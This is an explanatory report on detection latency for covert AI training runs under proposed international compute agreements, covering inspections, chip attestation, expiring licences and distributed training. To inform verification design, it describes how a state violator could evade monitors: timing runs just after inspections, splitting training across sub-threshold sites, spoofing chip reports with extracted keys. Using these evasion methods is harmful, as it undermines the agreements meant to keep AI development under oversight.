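# How quickly a covert AI training run could be detected under different monitoring regimes

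## What detection latency is and how it is measured

Detection latency is the time from the start of a violation of an agreement to a finding certain enough to act on. It matters for artificial intelligence (AI) because several groups have proposed international agreements that would limit how much computation anyone may use to train an AI model, and a state that secretly broke such a limit might finish training in only weeks or months. The other parties can still try to stop the training if they learn of it early, but once it ends, the developers can copy the finished model.

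### Training runs and the agreements that would limit them

Training sets the internal numbers, or parameters, of an AI model. Computers feed the model data, measure the error in its output, adjust the parameters slightly and repeat the cycle an enormous number of times. For the largest models, this takes tens of thousands of specialised chips working together for weeks. The usual measure of a run's size is its total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP (floating-point operations). A reference run of 10^26 FLOP on 50,000 H100-equivalents would last about 58 days if the chips achieved 40% of their peak speed. An H100-equivalent is a chip with the peak speed of one Nvidia H100, rounded here to 10^15 operations a second. A run is covert if its developer carries it out in secret when an agreement forbids it or requires the developer to declare it.

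Capping computation is a proxy for limiting what AI models can do. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) write in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that they would rather limit capabilities directly, but that nobody can confidently predict them before training. Outsiders may also be able to check computation. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists computing power among the most promising points for verification, partly because developers of the most advanced systems cannot do without it.

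Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt progress toward superintelligence, AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until someone can build it safely. Their draft agreement has the most concrete rules of any proposal considered here. It bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP. A developer planning a run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP must report it beforehand, open the code and data to review, and wait for written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site. Smaller runs need no permission. Further training of models that predate the agreement is capped separately at 10^23 FLOP. The reference run is a hundred times the main limit, and would pass 10^22 FLOP in about eight minutes and 10^24 in about fourteen hours.

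The draft also has rules for the chips themselves. Any cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents must sit in a facility that its government has declared to a joint technical body, and each government must update its register of clusters at least every 90 days. The number 16 follows from the FLOP limits. The MIRI team estimates that 16 H100s running efficiently would reach 10^22 FLOP in about a week but would need two years to reach 10^24. At declared facilities, chip use is verified continuously. Suspected sites elsewhere are subject to challenge inspections, at most 20 a year in any one country, and the host must grant access within 24 hours after the agreement's Executive Council approves the inspection by consensus. The council's initial members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection on its own soil. Either could also delay one, since the article on inspections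 sets no deadline for the council's decision.

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a looser proposal, *AI 2040: Plan A*. It is a year-by-year scenario, offered as a recommendation, in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to *Introducing Plan A* (2026), on the blog Astral Codex Ten, the two countries take joint control of the supply of new chips, trace the existing ones (about 98.5% of them, by the project's estimate) and move them to licensed data centers that each side can audit. Companies continue training large models there, under a capability ceiling that both countries raise together. Because a very large run can be lawful under Plan A, monitors have to tell permitted training from forbidden training, which is harder than detecting that large-scale training is happening.

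By December 2026 no agreement of either kind was in force. In September the two governments set up a dialogue due to meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). The White House statement, reproduced in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026), gives the dialogue's purpose as "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and adds a communication channel for incidents. In late November Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI, but neither side has explained how that will work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). The talks and the incident channel do not limit training or give either side a right to enter the other's data centers. Scher and colleagues concede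 that the political will for their draft does not yet exist.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager et al., 2025) argues that the political feasibility of an agreement can depend on how well states can tell whether the others are complying. A government that expects to learn of cheating only after the fact has less reason to sign.

### Declared and undeclared sites

A covert run can happen at a declared or an undeclared site. A declared site is a data center that its government has reported to the other parties and opened to agreed monitoring. The operator can disguise a run there as lawful work, and might tell inspectors that chips training a new model are answering users' questions with an existing one. Monitors already know where these chips are, so they have to establish what the chips are doing. An undeclared site is an unreported location that holds AI chips.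 Monitors first have to learn that it exists, but once they do, the presence of 50,000 chips is most of the evidence they need.

The difference also affects when to start counting. The violation normally begins with the run at a declared site, but it can begin months earlier at an undeclared one, because under the MIRI draft a hidden cluster is a breach once it exceeds 16 H100-equivalents. Any latency figure therefore needs a stated starting point, since the same discovery could be reported as a latency of 30 days or 200, depending on whether the count starts at the first training step or at the diversion of the chips.

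Larger data centers are easier to find. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably locate data centers as small as about 10,000 H100-equivalents, a fifth of what the reference run uses. But a site that analysts would eventually find may stay hidden for 58 days.

### Ways of watching

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) sorts ten methods by the cooperation each needs. Five need little or none from the suspected state: remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence. Three are inspections, which need access to data centers, chip factories and AI developers. The other two, location tracking and automatic reporting of unauthorised use, need rules on how manufacturers build chips.

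- On-chip reporting: each chip sends cryptographically signed statements about its identity, location or activity at set intervals, and a long silence counts as a warning. The hardware is not ready. Scher and colleagues, drawing on earlier estimates, expect two to five years of development before it could withstand a capable state that cheats in secret.
- Sensors at declared sites, which measure electricity, heat and network traffic from outside the chips. They run all the time but give only indirect evidence of what the chips are computing.
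- Inspections, in which people enter a site, count the hardware and examine records. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) treats these as something states could begin immediately if they granted physical access.
- Satellite and energy monitoring, which looks for buildings, cooling equipment, waste heat and unexplained power use, and so can reach sites that nobody declared.
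- Intelligence alone, with no agreed access of any kind. States then depend on informants, intercepts, and trade and bank records.

### The four delays inside detection latency

However the monitors watch, the time to a finding is a sum of four delays:

latency = waiting + collecting + analysing + deciding

Waiting is the time until the next observation that could reveal the violation, such as an inspection, satellite pass or chip report. Collecting is the time it takes to gather the evidence and get it to analysts. Analysing is the time they take to study the evidence and judge that it contains an anomaly. Deciding covers the rest, including the operator's chance to explain, any follow-up checks and the agreement of whoever has authority to declare a breach.

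Suppose inspectors visit a declared site every 30 days, and the reference run starts there 10 days after a visit.

| Day | Event | Delay that has just ended |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The covert run starts | |
| 20 | Inspectors arrive for their regular visit | Waiting, 20 days |
| 22 | They leave with copies of power and job records | Collecting, 2 days |
| 31 | Analysts find power use that the declared work cannot explain | Analysing, 9 days |
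| 45 | The parties reject the operator's explanation and make a finding | Deciding, 14 days |

The durations in this example are invented. On day 45 the run has completed 78% of its computation. More frequent visits would shorten only the wait for an inspection. Even if inspectors had arrived on the day the run began, the other delays would have taken 25 days. The main source of delay also differs between regimes. Continuous sensors nearly eliminate the wait, but an ambiguous power reading can take weeks to interpret. A defector with documents might make analysis quick, but a state that relies on one can't control when that person comes forward, so the wait has no upper limit.

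### Why latency is a probability distribution

The 20-day wait in the example depended on when the run started. A run that started the day before a visit would have led to a finding on day 26, and one that started just after the inspectors left would have led to a finding on day 55. A violator who knows the schedule will start just after a visit. Latency under this regime therefore ranges from 25 to 55 days, even with everything else fixed.

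Inspectors can also miss a violation. Suppose each visit has a 50% chance of detecting it, independently of the others, and the violator starts just after a visit. The first useful visit is on day 30, so there is a 50% chance of a finding by day 55. If that visit fails, the next is on day 60, two days after the run has ended, and would produce a finding on day 85 if it succeeds, provided the records survive. The cumulative chance of a finding is 75% by then and 87.5% by day 115. The average latency is 85 days. That average alone is misleading, because it is longer than the reference run even though the regime catches half of such runs before they finish.

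Average latency is infinite if some violations are never detected, even if monitors quickly find four covert sites out of every five. A more useful measure is the probability p of detecting a named kind of violation within t days of a stated starting point. For the hypothetical inspections above, p = 50% at t = 58 days. A full description of a regime is the whole curve of p against t, but one or two points are usually enough to compare regimes.

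This form captures both parts of what Wasil and colleagues say verification should ideally give, "early and reliable warning signs". They use "reliable" to mean that detection is very likely, which constrains p. They use "early" to mean that detection comes before a country gains any meaningful unauthorised advantage, which constrains t and may be stricter than requiring detection before the final day of training. They point to a precedent for the phrase in the 1946 report on the international control of atomic energy that Chester Barnard, Dean Acheson and others prepared for the US government, and nuclear inspectors later had to quantify the idea.

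### How nuclear inspectors set their deadlines

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. It defines a significant quantity as the approximate amount of nuclear material at which it cannot rule out that a state could make a nuclear explosive, such as 8 kg of plutonium or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kg of uranium-235. Conversion time is how long a state would need to turn the material into the metal components of a weapon. The agency assumes that all the necessary plants already exist and that the state has tested the process, and it excludes the time for transport and final assembly.

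The agency uses these estimates to derive a deadline for detection. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2001) defines detection time as the maximum time that may pass between a diversion and its detection, which should roughly match conversion time. It then sets "timeliness detection goals" for each category of material.

| Material | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium as metal | 7–10 days | One month |
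| The same materials as pure, unirradiated compounds | 1–3 weeks | One month |
| The same materials in irradiated fuel | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Low-enriched, natural or depleted uranium; thorium | 3–12 months | One year |

The goals determine how often inspectors must visit. A state could divert material the day after a visit, so a one-month goal requires the next visit within about a month. More exactly, the longest safe gap between visits is the goal minus the time it takes to collect evidence, analyse it and reach a decision. For the reference run, with a goal of 58 days and the 25 days of processing from the earlier example, inspectors must visit at least every 33 days. If the parties also want 10 days to respond, the gap shrinks to 23 days.

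For the most dangerous material, the detection goal is longer than the conversion time. A state with plutonium metal could make weapon components in 7 to 10 days, but the goal is a month, so inspectors could meet it and still arrive too late. The agency also relaxes its goals for states where it has concluded that no undeclared material or activities exist. The deadlines are evidently a compromise between how quickly material can be converted and what inspectors and host states can sustain, and an AI agreement would probably involve similar bargaining.

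The IAEA also treats detection as a matter of probability. In accounting for material, its inspectors plan their sampling around a 90% chance of detection where they want high assurance and 20% where they accept low assurance. They usually hold the probability of a false alarm at 5% or less, because a monitor that raised the alarm at every visit would never miss a violation. The 2022 edition of the IAEA's glossary gives, as an example of a performance target, a required probability of detecting the diversion of one significant quantity "within a period of time", which is equivalent to p within t days. The same edition redefines detection time as the time available for detection, for example from the diversion until the end of the path to a weapon. This is closer to a detection window, the period in which monitors can still notice a violation before it is complete, than to latency. The regime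 works only if the latency is shorter than the window.

Much of this scheme carries over to AI. A FLOP threshold replaces the significant quantity, the length of the training run replaces conversion time, and the worst-case assumption is that the violator has code, data and staff ready on the first day. But a training run has no fixed duration. The IAEA published the same conversion times in 2022 as in 2001 because the chemistry and metalworking behind them had not changed, whereas a violator who gathers twice as many chips can finish a training run in roughly half the time. Monitors therefore have to estimate how many chips the violator has and how well it can use them before they can set their deadline.

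## Working out how long a covert run takes

The length of a training run depends on how much computation it needs and how fast the chips supply it:

duration = total FLOP / (number of chips × peak speed × utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that training achieves. It falls well short of 100%, partly because chips often wait for data from memory or from each other. In the reference run, 50,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second and a utilisation of 40%, together perform 2 × 10^19 useful operations a second. At that rate, 10^26 operations take 5 million seconds, or about 58 days.

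Monitors will know most of these inputs only roughly, and a twofold error in any of them changes the estimated length of the run by a factor of two.

| Change to the reference run | Duration |
|---|---|
| None | 58 days |
| 100,000 chips | 29 days |
| 10,000 chips | 289 days |
| 20% utilisation | 116 days |
| 8-bit arithmetic | 29 days |
| 10^25 FLOP in total | 6 days |

The row on 8-bit arithmetic is included because chips calculate faster with less precise numbers. An H100 is about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with the 16-bit numbers used in the reference run, so monitors who assume 16-bit arithmetic may think they have twice as long to detect a run as they do.

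Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), a technical report on the model of that name, has enough detail to test the formula. The company trained the underlying model on 30 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), using 8,192 chips with a peak speed of 2.5 × 10^15 operations a second and a utilisation of about 20%. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per token for each active parameter, meaning each parameter the model uses on that token. With 35 billion active parameters, this comes to about 6.3 × 10^24 operations, and the formula gives 18 days. *MAI-1*, a set of online notes on Microsoft's models, infers from the company's figures for lost time that the run took about 510 hours, or 21 days, including 51 hours lost to restarts, repeated work and slowdowns. The estimate is close enough for planning inspections, but outsiders would seldom have such good inputs.

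### How legal limits set the window

Monitors have 58 days to stop the reference run before it finishes, but only about 14 hours to stop it before it passes the MIRI draft's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, four of which set a ceiling on total training computation. The ceiling is 10^24 FLOP in the MIRI draft, 10^25 in another and 10^27 in the other two. The reference cluster would take six days to reach 10^25 and 19 months to reach 10^27. The reference run would therefore stay below the ceiling in those last two proposals, although both would require a licence or monitoring from 10^25 FLOP.

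Limits on the size of unmonitored clusters matter just as much. At 40% utilisation, 16 H100-equivalents would need about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP. Scher and colleagues estimate two years because they assume 8-bit arithmetic and 50% utilisation. A violator who wants to finish sooner has to assemble a larger cluster, which itself breaches the limit.

Dividing the limit on training by the limit on cluster speed therefore gives the shortest time in which someone could exceed the training limit without exceeding the speed limit. The two proposals with a training limit of 10^27 FLOP show how much this time can vary. One bans clusters faster than 10^19 operations a second and the other bans those faster than 10^20, so the reference cluster, with a peak speed of 5 × 10^19, would be illegal only under the first. At 40% utilisation, the largest permitted cluster would need about eight years to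 reach the training limit under the first proposal and 289 days under the second. Negotiators can lengthen the minimum time by choosing a lower speed limit, without any improvement in sensors.

The MIRI draft is weaker on this point than the five-year figure suggests. It has a lower cap of 10^23 FLOP for models that predate the agreement, and a cluster small enough to escape registration could break it. At the same speed, 16 H100-equivalents would reach that cap in six months, or in 73 days on MIRI's own assumptions.

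The same number of FLOP also produces a more capable model each year. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, estimates that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of performance by a factor of three a year, with a range of two to six. If so, a model that the reference cluster takes 58 days to train this year could be matched in about 19 days next year. Training after the main run can have a similar effect. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* estimates that reasoning techniques cut the computation needed for the main run by roughly a factor of ten.

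Growth in the supply of hardware would also shorten a covert run. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that quarterly additions to the world's AI computing capacity have grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. A violator who diverted a constant share of that output would have a cluster 2.5 times as large each year, so after one year the reference run would take only 23 days. The agreements discussed here would control new chips, so this growth matters most if that control fails or the parties sign late.

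### How long frontier runs last

By industry estimates, GPT-4 was trained in 2022 for roughly 95 days on 25,000 chips of an older type. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, released in 2024, on 16,384 H100s. That run used 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, so the formula gives 67 days at 40% utilisation. Both runs are old now, but they lasted about as long as the reference run.

Epoch AI found that the training time of frontier language models has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020, based on 38 models that were among the five largest at their release. Total computation has grown faster, by a factor of about five a year. As of mid-2026, the largest known run was Grok 4's, which Epoch AI estimates at 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The reference cluster would need 289 days for a run of that size. Runs that use less computation can finish much sooner. Microsoft's took three weeks, and *EngGPT2* (2026) reports that the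 main phase of training a small Italian model took 23 days on at most 512 chips.

Epoch AI argues that runs can't keep getting longer, because beyond some point it pays to wait. Suppose a developer must finish by a fixed deadline. Starting later leaves less time to train, but the developer can buy better chips and use better algorithms. If efficiency improves at a continuous rate g, a run of length L that ends at the deadline yields an amount of useful computation proportional to L × e^(−gL). This is greatest when L = 1/g. When several things are improving at once, their rates add up:

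longest useful run = 1 / (hardware rate + software rate + budget rate)

Here each rate is the natural logarithm of the yearly growth factor. If computing per dollar grows 1.35 times a year and algorithms become three times as efficient each year, the limit is 1/(0.30 + 1.10) years, or 8.6 months. Epoch AI leaves out budget growth because a developer can add newly bought chips during a run. Allowing for uncertainty in the trends, it puts the limit between 6 and 14 months. It expects frontier runs to reach the limit around May 2027, though the date could fall between August 2025 and September 2029.

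An agreement that slowed AI progress would raise this limit, since there would be less to gain from waiting. Rahman, a researcher at MIRI, applied the formula to both situations in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026), and got a lower limit for the present by including budgets. The last column of the table below shows how many H100-equivalents, at 40% utilisation, could complete 10^26 FLOP within the limit.

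| Assumptions | Yearly growth: hardware, software, budgets | Longest useful run | Chips for 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, current trends | 1.35×, 3×, left out | 8.6 months | 11,000 |
| Rahman, current trends | 1.37×, 3×, 3.5× | 4.5 months | 21,000 |
| Rahman, under the MIRI draft | 1.06×, 1.5×, 1.03× | 740 days | 3,900 |

In the last case, a patient violator could complete the reference run's computation with fewer than a tenth of the chips that run used. The cluster would be well below the 10,000 H100-equivalents that Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably locate, but monitors would have two years to find it.

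The theory describes developers' past behavior poorly. In 2023, *Empirical Evidence Against the Longest Training Run* compared it with 95 past runs. The chips were on average two and a half years out of date, and researchers who replied to questions said they didn't generally delay training to wait for better hardware. The theory also ignores the value that chips keep after a run. Still, the longest run in the data lasted six months, which is within most versions of the theory's limit on run length. Commenting later on the paper, an Epoch researcher agreed that developers mostly weigh further improvement against the drawbacks of a late release, but expected a limit of about a year to hold while progress stays fast.

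A covert developer has no product launch to hurry for but must avoid getting caught. Rahman notes that this is a reason both to shorten a run and to lengthen it, because a long run gives informants and inspectors more time, while a short one needs more hardware, more money and larger or more numerous sites. It seems unwise for monitors to assume that a developer will choose one or the other.

### Where a run begins and ends

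So far "the run" has meant one continuous stretch of computation. That stretch is pre-training, in which a new model learns from a huge body of text. Developers also run experiments beforehand and train the model further afterwards.

Developers experiment before a long training run because a mistake in one is expensive. In a podcast quoted in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Anthropic researcher Sholto Douglas describes experiments as essential before committing to a big run. Microsoft's design went through five major generations, the last of which became the final model, and the company tested changes on a series of smaller models of increasing size. Most architecture tests used 100 to 200 tokens per active parameter. By the six-operations rule, such tests on models with up to 2.6 billion active parameters would stay below 10^22 FLOP, where the MIRI draft requires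 no permission. Much of the preparation for a forbidden run could thus consist of runs no larger than those the draft allows without permission, although it separately restricts research that advances frontier AI.

Berg and Ho (2025) suggest in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* that trial runs and scaling experiments may partly explain why OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took longer than expected. Published compute totals often leave out such work. For instance, the GPU-hours in *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) exclude tests, retries and discarded runs.

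Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that the final training of released models took 9.6% of the research computing budget at OpenAI, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. If a violator used the reference cluster for all its research and training, in the same proportions, the 58-day run would be part of a programme lasting 8 to 20 months.

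That is probably too long for a covert project. The budgets include research unrelated to any one model. They also measure spending, which overstates how many operations experiments perform, because experiments leave chips idle more often. A violator could also copy methods that others have tested. MiniMax's higher share fits the idea that followers need fewer experiments, but Z.ai's doesn't, and Denain and Wu consider the evidence inconclusive.

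After pre-training, developers use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earned good scores. Microsoft AI trained three specialist models this way: one for science and mathematics, one for programming, and one for helpfulness and safety. It then combined them into one model and ran a final round of reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning uses chips less efficiently than pre-training because the model must generate attempts before it can learn from them. In Microsoft's largest reinforcement learning job, 4,096 chips generated attempts while 768 updated the model.

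The later stages can therefore add far more time than computation. For *EngGPT2*, they accounted for about 3% of total FLOP but took about 18 days, compared with 23 for the main phase, and ran mostly on a fraction of the chips. The proportions may be different for a large model, but monitors who put total FLOP into the formula with a single utilisation figure will tend to estimate too early an end date for the project. The extra time helps monitors only if they can still detect a smaller group of chips at work.

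Training is even harder to time when developers keep updating a model. Scher and colleagues define a training run as any computational process that optimises a model's parameters, so fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count. Their definitions don't specify whether a series of updates to the same model is one run or many. A developer who trained a model a little further every week could keep each update below the limit while the total went far above it. The parties could prevent this by adding up all training on a model and its descendants from a fixed date. The violation would then begin with the update that took the total over the limit.

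### From the first chips to a usable model

Monitors have longer to detect a covert project than to detect its final run alone, especially if the violator has to build a new site. Suppose the violator spends 120 days gathering and installing chips, 60 days on tests, 58 days on the reference run and 30 days on reinforcement learning. The 120 days is close to the fastest construction on record, which according to Berg and Ho was just over four months for xAI's Colossus cluster. The figures for tests and reinforcement learning are invented.

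| Window counted from | To the end of the final run | To a usable model |
|---|---|---|
| First chips diverted | 238 days | 268 days |
| Cluster complete | 118 days | 148 days |
| First step of the final run | 58 days | 88 days |

Which row applies depends on the kind of monitoring. Customs records, chip registers and satellite images can expose a project in its first months, so the 268-day window applies. Power and network sensors at a declared site can't give such early warning, because the chips are already there legitimately and the tests may look like permitted work. That leaves 58 days to detect the main run, or 88 if the sensor data can also reveal reinforcement learning.

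A regime with several kinds of monitoring should keep these windows separate. In this example, a satellite programme that takes 150 days to find a new site would be quick enough if the count starts when the first chips go missing, but it would not help against a violator who already had a hidden cluster when the agreement took effect.

### Training spread over many sites

The formula treats all the chips as one machine, but they can be in different places. Google DeepMind's Gemini 1.0 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 reportedly trained across several AI supercomputers, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). Monitors would find it harder to detect a network of sites that are each too small to need registration. Kryś, Sharma and Egan list weaker detectability among the risks of spreading training out this way.

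In ordinary training, chips exchange their results at every step, over links thousands of times faster than a home internet connection. Newer methods need much less communication because each site trains its own copy of the model for a number of steps before the sites compress, share and average their changes.

This costs time in two ways. Chips may stand idle while data crosses a slow link, which lowers utilisation. Each operation also contributes less to the final model, because the copies drift apart between exchanges and averaging loses some of what they learned. The second cost adds another term to the formula:

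duration = total FLOP / (number of chips × peak speed × utilisation × efficiency)

Total FLOP here means the computation needed to produce the same model in a single cluster. At 50% efficiency, with nothing else changed, the reference run would take 116 days. In Rahman's model, infrequent exchanges usually reduce useful computation by 2–10%, and compression reduces it by about 1%. Averaging many diverging copies normally causes the largest loss, at 10–85%. This loss grows with the number of copies and shrinks as the model gets larger.

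Rahman built these relationships into a simulator and used it to study a well-funded developer who keeps every site at or below 16 H100-equivalents, relies on consumer-grade internet connections and trains for up to two years. The simulator searches for the cheapest hardware that could reach a given amount of training compute. That hardware costs less than $2 million for 10^24 FLOP and about $3.8 billion for 10^26. At 10^25 FLOP, spreading the work across sites costs about three times as much as using one cluster. A violator who couldn't afford the additional chips would have to train for longer instead. The 10^26 FLOP run would also produce a model only about as good as one from an efficient single-cluster run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP.

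These results mean that the 16-chip limit offers less protection than it seemed to. The five-year estimate holds for one isolated cluster, but ten linked clusters could do the same work in six months, plus the time lost to inefficiency. Rahman finds that even in six months instead of two years, the modelled networks exceed the relevant thresholds by wide margins.

The figures for the largest runs are much less certain than those for the smallest. Rahman based the main efficiency estimates on experiments with up to 16 copies of models of up to 16 billion parameters, then extrapolated to models up to 300 times larger and up to 250 times as many copies. The largest published run using these methods reached 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP. Rahman also assumes that the violator has enough good data and is willing to risk a long operation. The finding that small sites can together pass 10^24 FLOP needs far less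 extrapolation than the estimate for 10^26, and it is enough to show that a violator could get around the draft's main limit.

The MIRI draft already counted chips as a single cluster if they were networked to work together, so a hidden network was always a breach, but proving it was difficult. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) points out that the owner of one small site could deny that it belonged to anything larger. The original definition also measured clusters only by computing speed. A site full of chips with a lot of memory for their speed could therefore hold a much larger model while staying under the limit, which reduced the losses from spreading training across sites.

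MIRI therefore added a second limit, and the draft now also covers any cluster with more than 1,280 GB of high-bandwidth memory (the fast memory packaged with AI chips), which is the amount in 16 H100s. A violator who stays below this limit must either train a smaller model for longer than is efficient or split each copy of a larger model between sites, which then have to exchange data much more often. MIRI estimates that the change forces a violator to use five times as many sites. Its April 2026 announcement said the cost would nearly double, while Rahman's paper a month later estimated an increase of roughly 50% for a run of 10^25 FLOP. Neither increase would stop a determined state, but each additional site needs equipment, installation and maintenance, which involve more people who might report it.

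## Setting how often chips report and how long they may stay silent

If AI chips had to report on themselves, monitors could detect some covert runs without finding the site, by noticing that chips had gone missing. The reporting interval, which is the time between scheduled reports, and the grace period, which is how long a chip may stay silent before this counts as a breach, would largely determine how soon they noticed. Negotiators can choose both. Shortening them would speed up detection, but chips also fall silent because of power cuts, repairs and broken network links, and treating every such case as a breach would swamp investigators with false alarms.

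### How a chip reports on itself

Reporting relies on a pair of matching numbers called keys. The manufacturer stores a private key inside the chip, where nobody should be able to read it, and enters the public key in a register. The chip signs messages with the private key. Anyone who has the public key can check a signature but can't forge one. A report then takes five steps:

1. The verifier, which might be the manufacturer, a regulator or a joint agency, sends the chip a random number that it has never used before. This stops the operator from replaying an old report.
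2. The chip assembles a statement of its identity, its location or the work it has done.
3. It signs the statement together with the random number. The signed result is an attestation.
4. The verifier receives the attestation over the network, checks the signature against the register and compares the content with what the operator has declared.
5. The verifier restarts a timer for that chip. If the next report is due and no valid attestation has arrived, the grace period begins.

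In October 2026 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University published *Tracking AI Chips*, a study of ways to verify where exported chips are. According to *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026), a critical commentary from the R Street Institute, CSET compared three places to put the signing step. Ordinary software is the cheapest and least secure. Dedicated hardware is the most secure, but nobody can add it to chips already in use. CSET recommended firmware, the low-level software that controls the chip, as a middle course. The signing would happen in an isolated area that the computer's operating system cannot reach. Some chips under US export controls lack such an area.

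Timing gives evidence of a chip's location. A trusted "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a signal, or ping, and measures how long the signed answer takes. Light covers about 200 km of optical fibre in a millisecond, so a chip that answers over fibre within one millisecond is at most 100 km away. The operator can't make an answer arrive sooner than the distance allows but can delay it, so a slow answer shows very little about where the chip is. According to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, satellite positioning would be a poor substitute because its signals don't get through data center walls and are easy to fake.

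CSET puts the accuracy of this method at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to tell most countries apart but not neighbouring data centers. A violator could move 50,000 chips to an undeclared building ten miles away, keep them connected, and send location reports that looked correct throughout the run. The violator could also do the run at a declared site, since reports of identity and location don't reveal what a chip is computing. To reveal that, the chip also has to report on its work.

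The private key is the other weak point. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* treats its protection as the main security problem, because anyone who extracted the key could fake the chip's location. A cheap computer at the declared site could then answer in place of the missing chip. The chip would never seem silent, so a shorter reporting interval would make no difference. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose identifying each chip by measurable traits of its hardware instead of a stored key. Their prototype re-identified chips with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small-scale tests. It is quite unclear whether the method would work as well on millions of chips whose owners were trying to defeat it.

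### Reports, stored logs and expiring licences

A regime can use attestations only to inform people. Chips report at fixed intervals, monitors look for missing or inconsistent reports, and people decide what to do. A chip that stops reporting keeps working, so the violation continues until somebody intervenes.

Another option is for each chip to keep a log that inspectors read later. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes chips that record traces of their activity for confidential analysis. A log can show what a chip did while it was disconnected, which live reports can't. But if inspectors read logs every 90 days, the reference run could have been over for a month before they saw any evidence of it.

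With expiring licences, by contrast, a chip needs regular permission to keep running. The issuer signs a licence for a fixed period, the chip checks the signature, and if the period ends without a renewal, the chip stops or slows drastically. This limits how much a violator can compute as well as how long the violation can go undiscovered, because disconnected chips can run at full speed only until their current licence expires. For the reference cluster, the limits are as follows if the violator disconnects just after a renewal.

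| Licence length | Most the cluster could compute | Share of the reference run |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 5.2 × 10^25 FLOP | 52% |
| 14 days | 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP | 24% |
| 7 days | 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP | 12% |
| 1 day | 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP | 1.7% |
| 12 hours | 8.6 × 10^23 FLOP | 0.9% |

Only the 12-hour licence would keep the cluster below the MIRI draft's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP, but even a 14-day licence would stop the run at a quarter of its planned size, whether or not anyone had noticed it. A licence could also allow a fixed number of operations instead of a fixed time, so that the operator would gain nothing by tampering with the chip's clock.

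The limit holds only if the lock can withstand a state with physical access to the chip and the issuer has a reason to refuse renewal. Chips at a declared site that report on time will keep receiving licences while they train a forbidden model, unless renewal also depends on a credible account of what they are computing.

Whoever issues licences can shut down other people's data centers, so states may resist this design more than any other. Baker and colleagues urge caution about verification tools that can also be used for enforcement, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. In an agreement between the United States and China, a suspected country could then block a refusal to renew its own licences, much as either could block an inspection under the MIRI draft. This safeguard matters less for chips that have gone offline, since they can't receive a renewal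 even if the issuer grants one. If every renewal instead required both countries' signatures, either country could halt the other's chips by not signing.

Very short licences would also make the system fragile. R Street Institute warns that attackers could overwhelm landmark servers with traffic. Such an attack on a system that only collected reports would lose monitors some data, but an attack on servers that issued 12-hour licences could stop every licensed chip in the world within half a day. A longer licence gives more time for repairs but permits more forbidden computation.

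### The worst-case latency

If silence only raises an alarm, three periods have to pass before there is a finding:

worst-case latency = reporting interval + grace period + enquiry time

In the worst case, the violator disconnects the chips just after they report and starts training at once. With weekly reports, monitors cannot notice anything until the next report fails to arrive on day 7. A 14-day grace period then runs until day 21, and a 7-day enquiry leads to a finding on day 28, when the reference run is 48% complete. If the violator instead disconnects just before a report is due, monitors miss that report almost immediately and reach a finding seven days sooner, so latency in this regime ranges from 21 to 28 days.

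| Reporting interval | Grace period | Enquiry | Worst-case latency | Share of the reference run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 30 days | 14 days | 74 days | Run already over |
| 7 days | 14 days | 7 days | 28 days | 48% |
| 1 day | 14 days | 7 days | 22 days | 38% |
| 7 days | 7 days | 7 days | 21 days | 36% |
| 1 day | 3 days | 7 days | 11 days | 19% |

Switching from weekly to daily reports saves six days, and continuous reporting would save only seven. Halving the grace period saves just as much. Automatic reports take few resources to send, so most of the difficult bargaining would be about the grace period and the enquiry.

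These figures assume that training starts as soon as the chips go silent, which is possible only if they stay where they are or the new site is ready. A violator who has to remove 50,000 chips and install them elsewhere may need weeks before the first training step. If that took 30 days, the 28-day regime would produce a finding before the run began. Reporting is therefore more useful against diversion to a new site than against operators who disconnect the chips and train on them in the same building.

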